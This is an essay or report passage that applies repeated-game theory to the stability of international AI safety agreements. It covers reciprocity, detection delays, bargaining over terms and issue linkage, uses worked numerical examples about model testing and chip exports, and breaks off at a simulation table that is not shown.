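# Stability of International AI Agreements as Issues and Parties Multiply

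## What it means for an international agreement to be stable

An international agreement is an exchange of promises between states about what each will or won't do. States have made such agreements on nuclear arsenals, fisheries and the ozone layer, and researchers have recently drafted many proposals for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most of these proposals would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The usual argument for acting internationally is that harms from AI cross borders, and that a state that fears falling behind its rivals may neglect safety.

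An international agreement is *stable* when no party would gain by leaving or breaching it, given how the others would respond. A party is a state, or a body such as the European Union, that has accepted the agreement's obligations. A breach is any failure to do what the agreement requires, whether open or secret. Some argue that AI agreements become less stable as they take in more issues and more parties, and that narrower ones would last longer. This claim is contested, and it combines several ideas that need to be separated first.

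### Why agreements between states must enforce themselves

Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that sets the rules for other treaties, makes every treaty in force binding on its parties and requires them to perform it in good faith. A firm that breaks a contract can expect a court to make it pay, but states face no equivalent enforcement. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if all of them have consented to its jurisdiction, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) explains. The United States accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946 and withdrew from it in 1985. If a losing state ignores a judgment, the winner can ask the UN Security Council to enforce it, but the United States and China each hold a veto there.

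Treaty law supplies only a modest sanction. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend or terminate it. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), concludes more generally that international agreements have to be self-enforcing, meaning that the parties' own interests must keep them in.

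The law still matters. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* cites the custom that treaties are binding as one reason states are more likely to keep their commitments once these are legally binding. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers in an AI treaty would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. But reputation also works through self-interest, because a state that loses its good name will get worse terms from others.

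Technology might help enforce an agreement where no court can. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes AI chips with built-in rules that only key states acting together, or a large majority of participants, could change. Even a powerful state could not easily leave such an agreement quickly, though one that makes its own chips could leave gradually by going back to producing ordinary ones. More coercion is also not always better. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites studies of individual contracting in which coercive sanctions may crowd out the parties' own enforcement, and explores whether the same could happen between states.

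### A test that each state would rather skip

Suppose that two states, A and B, both have companies building frontier AI models, the most capable of their time. The states agree that no company will release such a model before testing it for dangerous capabilities for several months. Testing leaves the state that carries it out worse off by *c*. This net loss includes staff, delay and falling behind the rival, minus any protection the test gives the state's own citizens. Testing also gives the other state a benefit *b*, because a dangerous model released in one country can do damage in the other. Assume that *b* is greater than *c*. The table gives A's payoff first in each cell, then B's.

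| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | b − c, b − c | −c, b |
| **A skips** | b, −c | 0, 0 |

Suppose *b* is 3 and *c* is 1. If both states test, each gets 2. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one tests, it gets −1 and the other gets 3.

If B tests, A gets 3 by skipping and 2 by testing. If B skips, A gets 0 by skipping and −1 by testing. Skipping saves A the cost *c* whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip and get 0, though each would have got 2 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual skipping is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone.

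Signing a testing treaty doesn't change the payoffs in the table, but a fine larger than *c* for not testing would make testing the better choice for both states. No third party can collect such a fine, so the loss has to come from what the other state does later, which is possible only if the game is repeated. Repetition also makes it matter how much each state values future payoffs, which is measured by the discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 2 next year is worth 1.8 today to a state with a *δ* of 0.9, and 0.6 to a state with a *δ* of 0.3.

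*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) questions whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human performance in virtually all economically relevant work) often argue as if it were, saying that each state gains by racing, so no pause can hold. In the paper's model, two states choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. The outcome depends mainly on how bad the states think that catastrophe would be compared with the prize for winning.

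If they rate it low and are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma falls within this region. If they rate it high enough, both pause out of self-interest. Between these two regions, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In another region, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

In the testing example, a state that fears its own untested model enough has a *c* below zero, and the dilemma disappears. The reasoning is sound, but it rests on a preprint with a two-player model and a risk figure inferred from expert surveys. Much of the evidence that fear is rising comes from open letters and opinion polls, which are weak guides to how a government weighs catastrophe against falling behind. The prisoner's dilemma remains the harder case for an agreement, which is a good reason to start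 with it.

### Stability and four things that resemble it

The economic literature usually defines stability by two conditions. In Barrett's FAO report, an agreement is stable if no member wishes to withdraw and no outsider wishes to join. The first condition, which *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* calls internal stability, determines whether an agreement lasts. It has to cover secret cheating as well as withdrawal.

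A definition of stability also has to cover lawful withdrawal. Many treaties let a party leave after giving notice, and a state that does so does not breach the treaty. For a cap on AI training, Finke recommends a notice period of four months, roughly the fastest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. If a party would gain by giving notice, the agreement is unstable, even though leaving would be lawful.

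An agreement's stability depends largely on how the other parties would respond to a defection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats AI agreements as a pause in a race between two blocs, and considers how much the first to defect would improve its chance of winning before the other could restart. The smaller that gain, the more stable the agreement. Stability can also change over time. In an example from Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a pause on frontier AI is supportable for about 19 months but not afterward.

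Stability differs from reaching agreement. The United States and Russia agreed on the text of START II, which was meant to follow their first strategic arms reduction treaty, START I. But START II never entered into force, so there was never a working treaty to keep (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

*Wide membership* is also a poor guide to stability, because a state can break an agreement while remaining a member. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons but has no formal process for inspections. The Soviet Union, a party to it, secretly developed them until defectors exposed the programme.

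*Compliance* does not guarantee that an agreement is stable, either. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018. Inspectors reported that Iran was still complying at first, and Iran began to reduce its compliance only as American sanctions intensified. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, in 2023. Both governments said that they would stay within the treaty's numerical limits, but without inspections neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so.

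*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that states generally comply with their treaties but argues that this is not good evidence of cooperation, because high compliance often reflects what states choose to write into treaties. A government that promises only what it was going to do anyway will comply fully. Such a treaty lacks *depth*, the distance between what the parties do under the agreement and what they would have done without it.

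That leaves *effectiveness*, which a worked example from Barrett's FAO report illustrates. Ten identical countries suffer from the same pollution. Each unit that any of them cuts is worth 10 to every country, while the cost of cutting rises with the square of the amount. Acting independently, each country cuts 40 units and gets a net benefit of 3,800. If they cooperated fully, each would cut 400 units and get a net benefit of 20,000.

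Members of the agreement choose the cuts that are best for them jointly, so each cuts more as the group grows. With three members, each cuts 120. If one leaves, it goes back to cutting 40 and the other two drop to 80 each. The leaver saves 1,600 in costs and loses 1,600 in benefits, so it gains nothing by leaving. With four members, each cuts 160, and a leaver would save 3,000 and lose only 2,400, so it leaves. The stable agreement therefore has three members out of ten, and most of the pollution remains. It raises the total net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, which is about 12% of the improvement needed to reach the maximum of 200,000.

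These properties can also occur together. Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, and every UN member later ratified it. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, the parties completed the global phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons by 2010. The protocol is evidence against any general claim that large agreements are weak.

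### What an AI agreement can contain

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts proposals for international AI bodies into seven models, from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. Stability depends on the commitment each party makes, and there are three kinds: sharing information, following a common procedure, and restraining development.

*Disclosure* commitments belong to the first kind. A state agrees to share information it might have kept secret, such as which large training runs are under way, what tests found, or what went wrong after release. One proposal in Maas and Villalobos's review includes a standardised database of AI incidents and a registry of crucial systems. The main drawback is the loss of secrecy. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States once rejected a verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention over worries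 about proprietary information, and AI companies hold a lot of such information.

*Testing* commitments are common procedures. A state makes its developers run agreed evaluations for capabilities such as cyber-offence or weapons acquisition before they release a model or develop it further. If a bad result blocks release, the procedure becomes a restraint, and complying requires the state to give up much more. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science in which rewording a prompt can change the result considerably, and they cite the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A state could therefore run every required test badly and leave the other parties unsure whether it had breached the agreement.

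*Compute* commitments concern the processing power used to train or run models, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). They can take any of the three forms. Parties might report training runs above a threshold, audit the resulting models, or forbid such runs outright. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to mark models with "systemic risk". Finke points out that even an outright cap would slow AI development without stopping it, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models below the limit.

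The three kinds of commitment give states different reasons to cheat. Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, argued that states struggle to enforce cooperation but coordinate fairly easily. In a coordination problem, each side wants to do what the others are doing, as with driving on the same side of the road. A common test could work like that if passing it once opened every party's market. Restraint usually doesn't, because the state that restrains itself gives something up while the others benefit. A treaty's design can sometimes turn an enforcement problem into a coordination problem. *Earth stewardship* credits the Montreal Protocol's success partly to the threat of trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. AI diplomacy up to 2024 mostly produced shared definitions of risk and voluntary standards,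 which require little sacrifice from states.

### The claim in four premises

The claim that widening weakens AI agreements consists of four premises:

1. Reciprocity and linkage sustain bargains. Reciprocity means making one's own cooperation depend on the other side's. Linkage means making conduct or concessions on one issue, say chip exports, depend on conduct or concessions on another, say model testing.
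2. Adding issues weakens those bargains.
3. Adding parties weakens them.
4. Narrower mandates restore stability, a mandate being the range of issues that a negotiation or institution is authorised to deal with.

The first two premises are in tension. If a state can respond to skipped tests by withholding chips, then adding the second issue increased the penalty for cheating and made the agreement stronger. For the second premise to hold too, adding another issue must at some point increase temptation or confusion more than it increases the penalty.

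The premise about parties has the best theoretical support. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built two different models, and in both, agreements achieved little when many countries shared the resource. But both are models of environmental problems, and one environmental agreement, the Montreal Protocol, has universal membership.

Cutting issues or parties would not necessarily improve matters, even if having more of them does weaken agreements. Dropping an issue also removes the threats that went with it, and a small stable agreement may be like the one with three members out of ten. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) recommended splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

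## How reciprocity holds two parties to a bargain

States A and B in the testing example would both skip testing if they faced the choice only once. But their companies will keep building new models, so the two governments will face it repeatedly, and each can make its own testing depend on what the other did before. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) illustrates this reciprocity with spy satellites. Each superpower could leave the other's satellites alone because shooting one down would have meant losing its own. Whether such a threat works depends on how much each state cares about the future and how soon it would detect a breach.

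### How patient the parties must be

Suppose each state tests as long as both have always tested, and never tests again after any breach. This is the harshest rule available, and game theorists call it a grim trigger. As before, *c* is the cost of testing, *b* the benefit to the other state and *δ* the discount factor.

If A keeps the agreement, it gets *b* − *c* in this period and every later one, which is worth

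(b − c)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

If A breaches, it gets *b* in the first period, while B is still testing, and 0 from then on. So A keeps the agreement when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives *b* − *c* ≥ *b* − *δb*, which simplifies to

δ ≥ c/b.

With *b* at 3 and *c* at 1, the agreement holds only if each state values the next period at least a third as much as this one. A state with a *δ* of 0.8 gets 10 from keeping the agreement and 3 from breaching it. A state with a *δ* of 0.3 gets only 2.86 from keeping it, so it breaches.

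Meeting this condition makes it possible for the agreement to hold but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to skip, both will skip, however patient they are. Carrying out the threat after a breach also makes both states lose 2 in every period, so they have good reason to drop the punishment and start again. A state that expects this has less to fear from breaching the agreement. The grim trigger is therefore best read as the upper limit of what reciprocity can enforce in this game.

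### What late detection costs

So far B has responded in the period right after the breach. Now let *L* be the number of periods in which A collects the gain before B finds out and responds. A's breach is then worth

b(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) = b(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is still worth (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*), so A keeps it when *b* − *c* ≥ *b* − *b*δ^L, or

δ^L ≥ c/b.

The table gives the result for *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *δ* = 0.8. Keeping the agreement is worth 10 in every row.

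| Periods before B responds (L) | δ^L | Value to A of breaching | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 3.00 | keep |
| 2 | 0.640 | 5.40 | keep |
| 3 | 0.512 | 7.32 | keep |
| 4 | 0.410 | 8.86 | keep |
| 5 | 0.328 | 10.08 | breach |

Cooperation survives a delay of four periods but fails at five, even though the states' patience and the value of testing stay the same. The limit in calendar time depends on the length of a period. If a *δ* of 0.8 applies to a year, the agreement can last through almost five years of undetected cheating. If it applies to three months, which may be closer to how governments think during a technological race, the limit is about fifteen months.

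Fearon derives a more general version of this condition, in which a breakdown can give the parties payoffs below zero. The worse a breakdown would be for them, the longer the delay they can tolerate. If states could detect and answer a breach instantly, cheating would bring no gain.

### Tit-for-tat and the use of forgiveness

A permanent end to cooperation is a heavy penalty for something that may have been an accident. Under *tit-for-tat*, which is milder, a state tests in the first period and afterwards does whatever the other did in the period before. If A skips once and then returns to testing, it saves *c* = 1 now, but in the next period it tests while B skips and gets −1 instead of 2, a loss of *b* = 3. A doesn't benefit from the breach as long as *δ* ≥ *c*/*b*. In this game, tit-for-tat therefore deters a breach at the same level of patience as the grim trigger.

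Tit-for-tat works badly when states make mistakes. Suppose A tests properly, but B's intelligence service reports that it didn't. B skips testing in the next period, A retaliates in the period after that, and they keep alternating. Each then alternates between payoffs of 3 and −1, averaging 1 instead of 2, even though neither cheated first. Only another mistake or a decision to forgive can end the cycle.

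A state that plays *generous tit-for-tat* always tests after the other state has tested, and overlooks some breaches at random by testing anyway. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025) simulated players who learn by comparing their payoff with what another strategy would have earned. Those who learned to cooperate in a single repeated game used a strategy close to generous tit-for-tat. One of the simulated games had the same payoffs as the testing example.

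B can forgive only some breaches, because forgiveness weakens the deterrent. If B overlooks a share *p* of breaches, the condition becomes *δ*^L(1 − *p*) ≥ *c*/*b*. At a *δ* of 0.8, B can overlook up to 58% of breaches if it responds in the next period, but only 19% if it takes four periods. A must also be unable to predict which breaches B will overlook. Poor monitoring increases the need for forgiveness by producing more false accusations, but it also slows detection, which reduces the share of breaches B can overlook.

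The idea that tit-for-tat could sustain cooperation between rivals became famous largely through two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, ran in the 1980s. People submitted programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each program played every other, and the highest average payoff won. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament against 14 entries and the second in a field of 63. In the second, entrants didn't know how long the matches would last, so they couldn't plan a breach for the final move. Axelrod thought tit-for-tat succeeded because it never breached first, answered breaches, went back to cooperating afterwards, wasn't designed to outscore its opponent and was easy to understand.

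Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the tournament's original code and ran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and another 31% went to a program by Otto Borufsen that behaves much like tit-for-tat but has ways of escaping from mutual retaliation. They found that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repetitions with the field of 176 strategies described in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, concluded that its success depends on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the payoffs.

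Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) made the broadest of these comparisons in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, using 195 strategies and 45,600 tournaments. No strategy did well in all conditions. The researchers kept Axelrod's advice to answer both cooperation and breach, but added that strategies should retaliate quickly in short matches and be generous where mistakes occur. Reciprocity has therefore held up better than tit-for-tat itself. But a tournament measures a program's average performance against many unfamiliar opponents. Two governments with a treaty each face one opponent they know well, so the inequality above is a better guide for them than any ranking.

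### Exact exchange and general balance

The parties to a treaty rarely make identical moves. Robert Keohane's 1986 article *Reciprocity in international relations*, in the journal International Organization, distinguishes two forms of reciprocity. *Specific* reciprocity is the exchange of items of equivalent value between identified partners, as when two states each open one laboratory to the other's inspectors. *Diffuse* reciprocity requires only a general balance over time, often within a group, and depends on a sense of obligation. Keohane took the idea partly from the sociologist Peter Blau, who argued that social exchange, unlike economic exchange, requires trust because the parties don't specify the benefits.

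Specific reciprocity suits rivals because each can stop cooperating as soon as the other does. But somebody has to decide what counts as equivalent. If A has three frontier AI companies and B has one, a test-for-test exchange could mean equal numbers of tests or equal shares of the models released, and each state will prefer the measure that requires less of it. A dispute over the measure can look like a breach and set off retaliation. Under diffuse reciprocity, states would accept the imbalance, but one of them could also fall behind on its obligations for a long time before anyone could say it had cheated.

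Retaliating in kind is also sometimes hard. Keohane points out that reciprocity may be unattainable when one side considers the other's conduct wrong, and gives the example of answering a hostage-taking by seizing innocent hostages. A government that believes untested models endanger its citizens has a similar problem, because answering skipped tests by skipping its own would, in its view, put those citizens at risk. It may do better to retaliate on another issue, such as chip exports.

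### Why a longer future makes terms harder to agree

The repeated game takes the terms as given, but states have to choose among many possible treaties and disagree about which is best. Fearon therefore models cooperation in two phases. First, two states bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. Each holds out for its favourite, and both go without the benefits of a deal until one gives in. Then they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal.

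States that care more about the future are easier to hold to a deal once they have made it. But they also have more reason to hold out, because the winner will enjoy the better terms for longer and another year of waiting matters less. When the states don't settle at once, the average wait in the model is

(x − y) / [r(1 + k₁ + k₂ − (x − y))].

Here *x* − *y* is the gap in value between the two deals, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement, and *r* is the yearly discount rate, which is lower for more patient states. In Fearon's example, the gap is 1, each state loses 5 a year and the discount rate is 10%. The average wait is then one year, and the states have a 63% chance of agreeing within that time. If the discount rate falls to 2%, the average wait rises to five years.

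The early Cold War is Fearon's main case. American and Soviet leaders both expected to deal with each other for decades, which should have favoured arms control, yet they rejected it through most of the 1950s. In a 1955 memo, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production indefinitely, so the United States had a bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". This was a reason to wait for better terms, and Dulles may still have seen a possible gain from a deal. However, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could realistically get.

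This evidence is suggestive at best. Fearon calls the assessment preliminary and notes that discount rates are hard to compare across cases. The model also allows only two deals. When states can divide the gains in any proportion, standard bargaining theory predicts immediate agreement if they know each other's interests, but no single outcome if they don't. Still, the argument explains how studies of actual negotiations, such as Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne's study of the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, could find little fear of cheating even if enforcement is a serious problem. States that expect a deal to be unenforceable don't bargain seriously over it, so scholars mostly observe negotiations where enforcement looked manageable.

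### AI terms that decide who leads

Suppose A is ahead of B in frontier AI and both want to limit training. One treaty would freeze each state's training at its present scale, keeping A ahead. Another would set a common ceiling that B could reach within two years. On Fearon's argument, the longer they expect the treaty to last, the longer each will hold out for its own version. A may also think, as Dulles did, that time is on its side.

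Other features of AI could speed up agreement. If both governments fear a catastrophe, they lose a lot by going without a treaty. In Fearon's example, doubling what both states lose each year without a deal cuts the average wait from a year to six months. AI also changes quickly, so a limit written for today's systems may not matter for long. States in Fearon's model settle sooner when the gains from cooperating will last only a short time, because they have less to win by holding out.

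This suggests writing short treaties and renegotiating them often, but a fixed end date makes enforcement harder. If both states know which period is the last, neither will test in it, because the other cannot respond afterward. Neither then has a reason to test in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Keohane notes that this result depends on perfect information, and that even a little uncertainty about the other side can make reciprocity rational again. A two-year treaty could therefore be easier to agree on than a permanent one and still be enforceable if both sides expect to renew it, but not if both expect it to lapse.

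The terms may also change how much power each state has later. If the common ceiling lets B catch up, B could use its new strength to demand more, and it can't credibly promise not to. Political scientists call this the relative-gains problem. Fearon argues that it blocks agreement only if the states also can't divide the gains in a way that preserves their current balance of power. The freeze would ease A's fear by preserving that balance, but B likes that version least and so has a reason to hold out.

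### When reciprocity fails between two parties

These calculations all assume that a breach returns both states to where they started. A breach of an AI agreement might instead give A a lead that B could never recover. Suppose A gets *w* instead of 0 in every period after the breakdown. With a *δ* of 0.8 and a response in the next period, A breaches if *w* is above 1.75, even though keeping the agreement gives it 2 per period. If *w* is 2 or more, A breaches however patient it is, because it values the permanent lead at least as highly as permanent cooperation. Fearon makes the same point about civil wars, where one breach by the faction that gains power can leave its opponents permanently too weak to retaliate. How large *w* could be for AI is disputed, and models of breakout from compute limits provide only rough estimates.

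To retaliate, a state must also be able to detect the other side's breach. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections because it expected the United States to use them for spying, and American governments argued that arms control was unenforceable without inspections. The two states made progress where they could do without inspectors. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could easily detect from outside, and satellites later allowed each side to monitor the missile limits of the 1970s. If a state skips an AI test or runs it carelessly, other states can't detect this from outside in the same way.

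Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating, however. With a *δ* of 0.8, A does no better by cheating if B has a one-in-eight chance of catching it in each period. Such a breach would last eight periods on average, yet A would cheat if it knew that B would catch it after exactly five. The risk of early detection is a strong deterrent because the early gains are worth most, which is an argument for surprise inspections over scheduled ones.

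Governments may be less patient than the states they represent. A government that cares only about its own time in office multiplies *δ* by its chance of surviving to the next period. At a *δ* of 0.8, it will breach if that chance is below 42%, or below 72% if the other side needs two periods to respond. Assuming that a government cares only about its time in office is extreme, since parties and ministries outlast individual leaders. In a study of monetary cooperation between the world wars, cited by Fearon, Beth Simmons used government instability as a measure of short time horizons but expected it to explain only a small part of the differences in cooperation. Instability also gives the partner less reason to keep a promise if it expects the next government to abandon the deal anyway. Joanne Gowa, reviewing Axelrod's work in the same issue of International Organization as Keohane's article,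 criticised the theory for understating what happens inside states.

Unequal exposure to retaliation also weakens reciprocity, because the agreement lasts only if the party with less to lose also has reason to keep it. Suppose that B's computer networks are easier to attack, so that B loses an extra 0.5 whenever A skips its tests. B will now keep the agreement even if cheating takes five periods to detect, but A will still keep it only if detection takes four or fewer. If B pays A 0.1 per period while the agreement lasts, both will keep it even with a five-period delay. Fearon similarly concludes, more generally, that even-handed terms are the easiest to enforce between equally exposed states, but that a state that would suffer little from a breakdown may stay only if the terms favour it.

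## How linking issues strengthens a bargain

A state can keep a less exposed partner in an agreement by linking the agreement to another issue on which that partner has more to lose, instead of paying it to stay. Linkage can create a deal that neither side would accept on a single issue, and it can enforce a deal by giving a cheater more to lose, but the same link doesn't always do both.

### Creating a deal by trading concessions

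Suppose state A makes the most advanced AI chips and state B wants to buy them, while A wants B's companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Testing would leave B worse off by 2 units a year and A better off by 5. Selling chips would leave A worse off by 2, because it strengthens a rival, and B better off by 5. Each state would refuse a treaty that covered only its own concession, but a treaty covering both would leave each better off by 3 a year.

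Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, argued that linking issues can benefit both sides. They applied the economic theory of exchange, in which people trade because they value the same things differently, to concessions between states. They observed that most well-known proposals for linkage seemed instead to come from states trying to extend a strong position on one issue to others. The Nixon administration, for example, got Japan to accept a textile pact by linking it to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since 1945.

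Adding an issue can also ruin a deal. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) examined what happens when negotiators add or remove issues and parties. A new issue may create or enlarge the *zone of possible agreement*, the set of terms that every party prefers to no deal. It may instead shrink or destroy that zone, or let a powerful party take more for itself. Suppose A also demands that B give up a military AI project. The project is worth 7 to B, and ending it is worth only 0.5 to A. The wider treaty would bring total benefits of 10.5 and total costs of 11, so no payment between the two could leave both better off unless A drops the demand.

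Every added issue also takes time and expertise to negotiate. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that Tollison and Willett, as well as Sebenius, stressed these transaction costs.

A state can use the concession that secured a deal to enforce it only if the state can still withdraw that concession. Once the United States had returned Okinawa, it could no longer threaten to keep it. Similarly, if B promises to test for ten years and A delivers all its chips in the first, B has little reason to continue testing after the delivery. If A sold the chips yearly instead, it could withhold later sales if B stopped testing.

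### Enforcing a deal by widening the penalty

Two states could make two exchanges with the same obligations on both sides: warning each other about security flaws in AI systems, and reporting their large training runs to each other. Sending warnings lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period and raises the other state's by 5. Reporting training runs also lowers a state's payoff by 1 but raises the other's by only 1.5. If each state answers a breach in the next period, an exchange on its own holds when *δ* ≥ *c*/*b*, as in the testing example. With a *δ* of 0.5, the exchange of warnings holds because *c*/*b* is 1/5, or 0.2, but the exchange of reports doesn't because *c*/*b* is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

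Suppose the states link the two exchanges, so that a breach of either ends both for good. A state that stops reporting will lose the warnings too, so it may as well stop sending its own warnings at the same moment. The link therefore has to deter a breach on both issues at once. Writing the warnings as issue 1 and the reports as issue 2, a state keeps the package when

(b₁ − c₁ + b₂ − c₂)/(1 − δ) ≥ b₁ + b₂,

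which simplifies to

δ ≥ (c₁ + c₂)/(b₁ + b₂).

The total cost is 2 and the total benefit is 6.5, so the package holds at any *δ* of at least 0.31. At a *δ* of 0.5, keeping it is worth 9, compared with 6.5 for breaching it.

| | Cost | Benefit | Lowest δ at which it holds | Slack at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings alone | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Reports alone | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | −0.5 |
| Both, linked | 2 | 6.5 | 0.31 | 2.5 |

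The last column gives each exchange's *slack*, the amount by which the future loss from a breach exceeds the immediate gain. A state that stops sending warnings saves 1 now and loses 4 in later periods, a slack of 3. A state that stops reporting saves 1 now and loses only 0.5 later, a shortfall of 0.5. Linking the two works because the spare deterrence on warnings covers the shortfall on reports. That spare deterrence is finite, so a package can include only a limited number of issues with a shortfall.

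McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, proved an early version of this result. He extended Axelrod's work to two players playing several repeated prisoner's dilemmas at once, and showed that linked strategies could support cooperation in games where it would not be rational if each were played alone.

### Why identical issues add nothing

If the states link two exchanges that are both like the reports, each state gives up a total of 2 and receives a total of 3. The package needs a *δ* of 0.67, the same as each exchange alone, because linking doubles both the penalty for cheating and the gain from cheating on both exchanges at once.

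Economists studied linkage between markets before political scientists widely took up the idea. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, asked when firms that meet in several markets find it easier to collude. According to Rossetti and colleagues' summary, when the same partners play identical, symmetric games, linking the games allows full cooperation only if each game alone would allow it. Linkage uses spare enforcement power where there is plenty to make up for a shortage elsewhere, so the issues or the parties must differ in some way. Tying tests for cyber-offence to tests for weapons design would not make an AI treaty easier to enforce if both kinds of test had the same costs and benefits.

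The parties can also differ in how much they benefit from each issue, in which case linking the issues can sustain two agreements that would both fail alone. Suppose mutual inspection of data centres is worth 3 to A and 1.5 to B, while an exchange of safety research is worth 1.5 to A and 3 to B. Taking part in either costs each state 1. With a *δ* of 0.5, a state keeps an agreement only if its benefit is at least twice its cost, so B would breach the inspection agreement and A would breach the research agreement. If they link the two, each state gets 4.5 at a cost of 2, and both comply. Linking has the same effect as the side payment that kept an unevenly exposed state in the testing agreement, but neither government has to send the other money.

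### When one issue changes the value of another

These calculations assume that a state values each issue separately. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* distinguishes two cases in which it doesn't. Linking the issues increases total enforcement power if they are substitutes and reduces it if they are complements.

This matters for anyone who wants to use trade to enforce AI commitments. Suppose B can get computing power either by importing A's chips or by renting A's data centres. Either alone is worth 4 to B, but both together are worth only 6, because they meet the same need. If B has both, losing one leaves it worse off by 2, while losing both leaves it worse off by 6. A's threat to withdraw both at once is therefore stronger than the two separate threats combined.

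Chips and the networking equipment that joins them into clusters are closer to complements. Suppose each is worth 1 to B on its own and the two together are worth 6. B loses 5 if one is withdrawn, so a threat to withdraw the other as well adds only 1. For complements, *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* suggests that governments may do better to delegate the issues to separate, independent agencies.

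The rule about identical issues also has an exception. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* considers firms that value each extra unit of profit less than the one before, for reasons such as taxation and managers' incentives. Contact across markets always helps such firms collude, and may allow collusion in every market even when no single market would have supported collusion on its own.

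A small example shows how this can happen. In each of two identical exchanges, a state gives up 1 and receives 1.9, and *δ* is 0.5. In any one period, the state counts total gains above 3 at half their value.

- If there is only one exchange, a state gets 1.8 by keeping it and 1.9 by breaching it, so it breaches.
- If there are two unlinked exchanges, keeping both is worth 3.6. Breaching one gives 2.8 now and leaves 0.9 in later benefits from the other, a total of 3.7, so the state breaches.
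- If the states link them, breaching one gives 2.8 and nothing afterwards. Breaching both brings in 3.8, which the state counts as only 3.4. Both are below 3.6, so the state complies.

Cheating on every issue at once brings a large total gain, but that total is worth less than it appears if each additional gain matters less than the one before. This argument comes from the theory of the firm. A government that mainly wants to avoid falling far behind might value gains this way, but one that wants to win a race outright could value the last gains most.

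### Players who learn to link their games

Even if a linked agreement would hold once made, states still have to reach it. In *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020) simulated a population of 50 players who met in pairs and played two repeated games side by side. The games had the same structure as the testing example. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 in both games and raised the partner's by 5 in one game and 3 in the other.

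Nobody cooperated at the start. Now and then a player tried a random new strategy or considered copying another player, and was more likely to copy one who earned more. In the unlinked version, players could respond to a breach only in the game where it happened, while in the linked version they could respond in either game or both. The table gives the average cooperation rates over 1,000 simulations.

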